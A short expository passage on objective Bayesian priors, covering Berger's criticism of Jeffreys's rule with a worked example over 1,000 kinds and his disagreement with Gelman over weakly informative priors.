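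In a talk, Berger (2025) described Jeffreys's rule as the most commonly used objective prior, and said it works well for a single unknown but has counterexamples when there are several. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of thing, and we have seen three individuals, two of them of the same kind. The rule adds half an imaginary observation to each kind, which is the same as setting λ = 500 in Carnap's formula. The probability that the next individual is of the kind seen twice is then 2.5/503, or about 0.005. Berger prefers to share a single imaginary observation among all the kinds, which gives 2.001/4, or about 0.5.

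In a blog post with the same title as Berger's article, *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006), Gelman agreed with much of the article but thought that Berger relied more than he needed to on priors that don't add up to 1. Gelman prefers weakly informative priors, which do add up to 1 but are vague, and he would check the fitted model against the data. Berger complained that people often used weakly informative priors that objective Bayesians know to give ridiculous answers, and then called themselves subjectivists to avoid criticism. In his "more provocative moments", he claims that "the only true subjectivists are the objective Bayesians".
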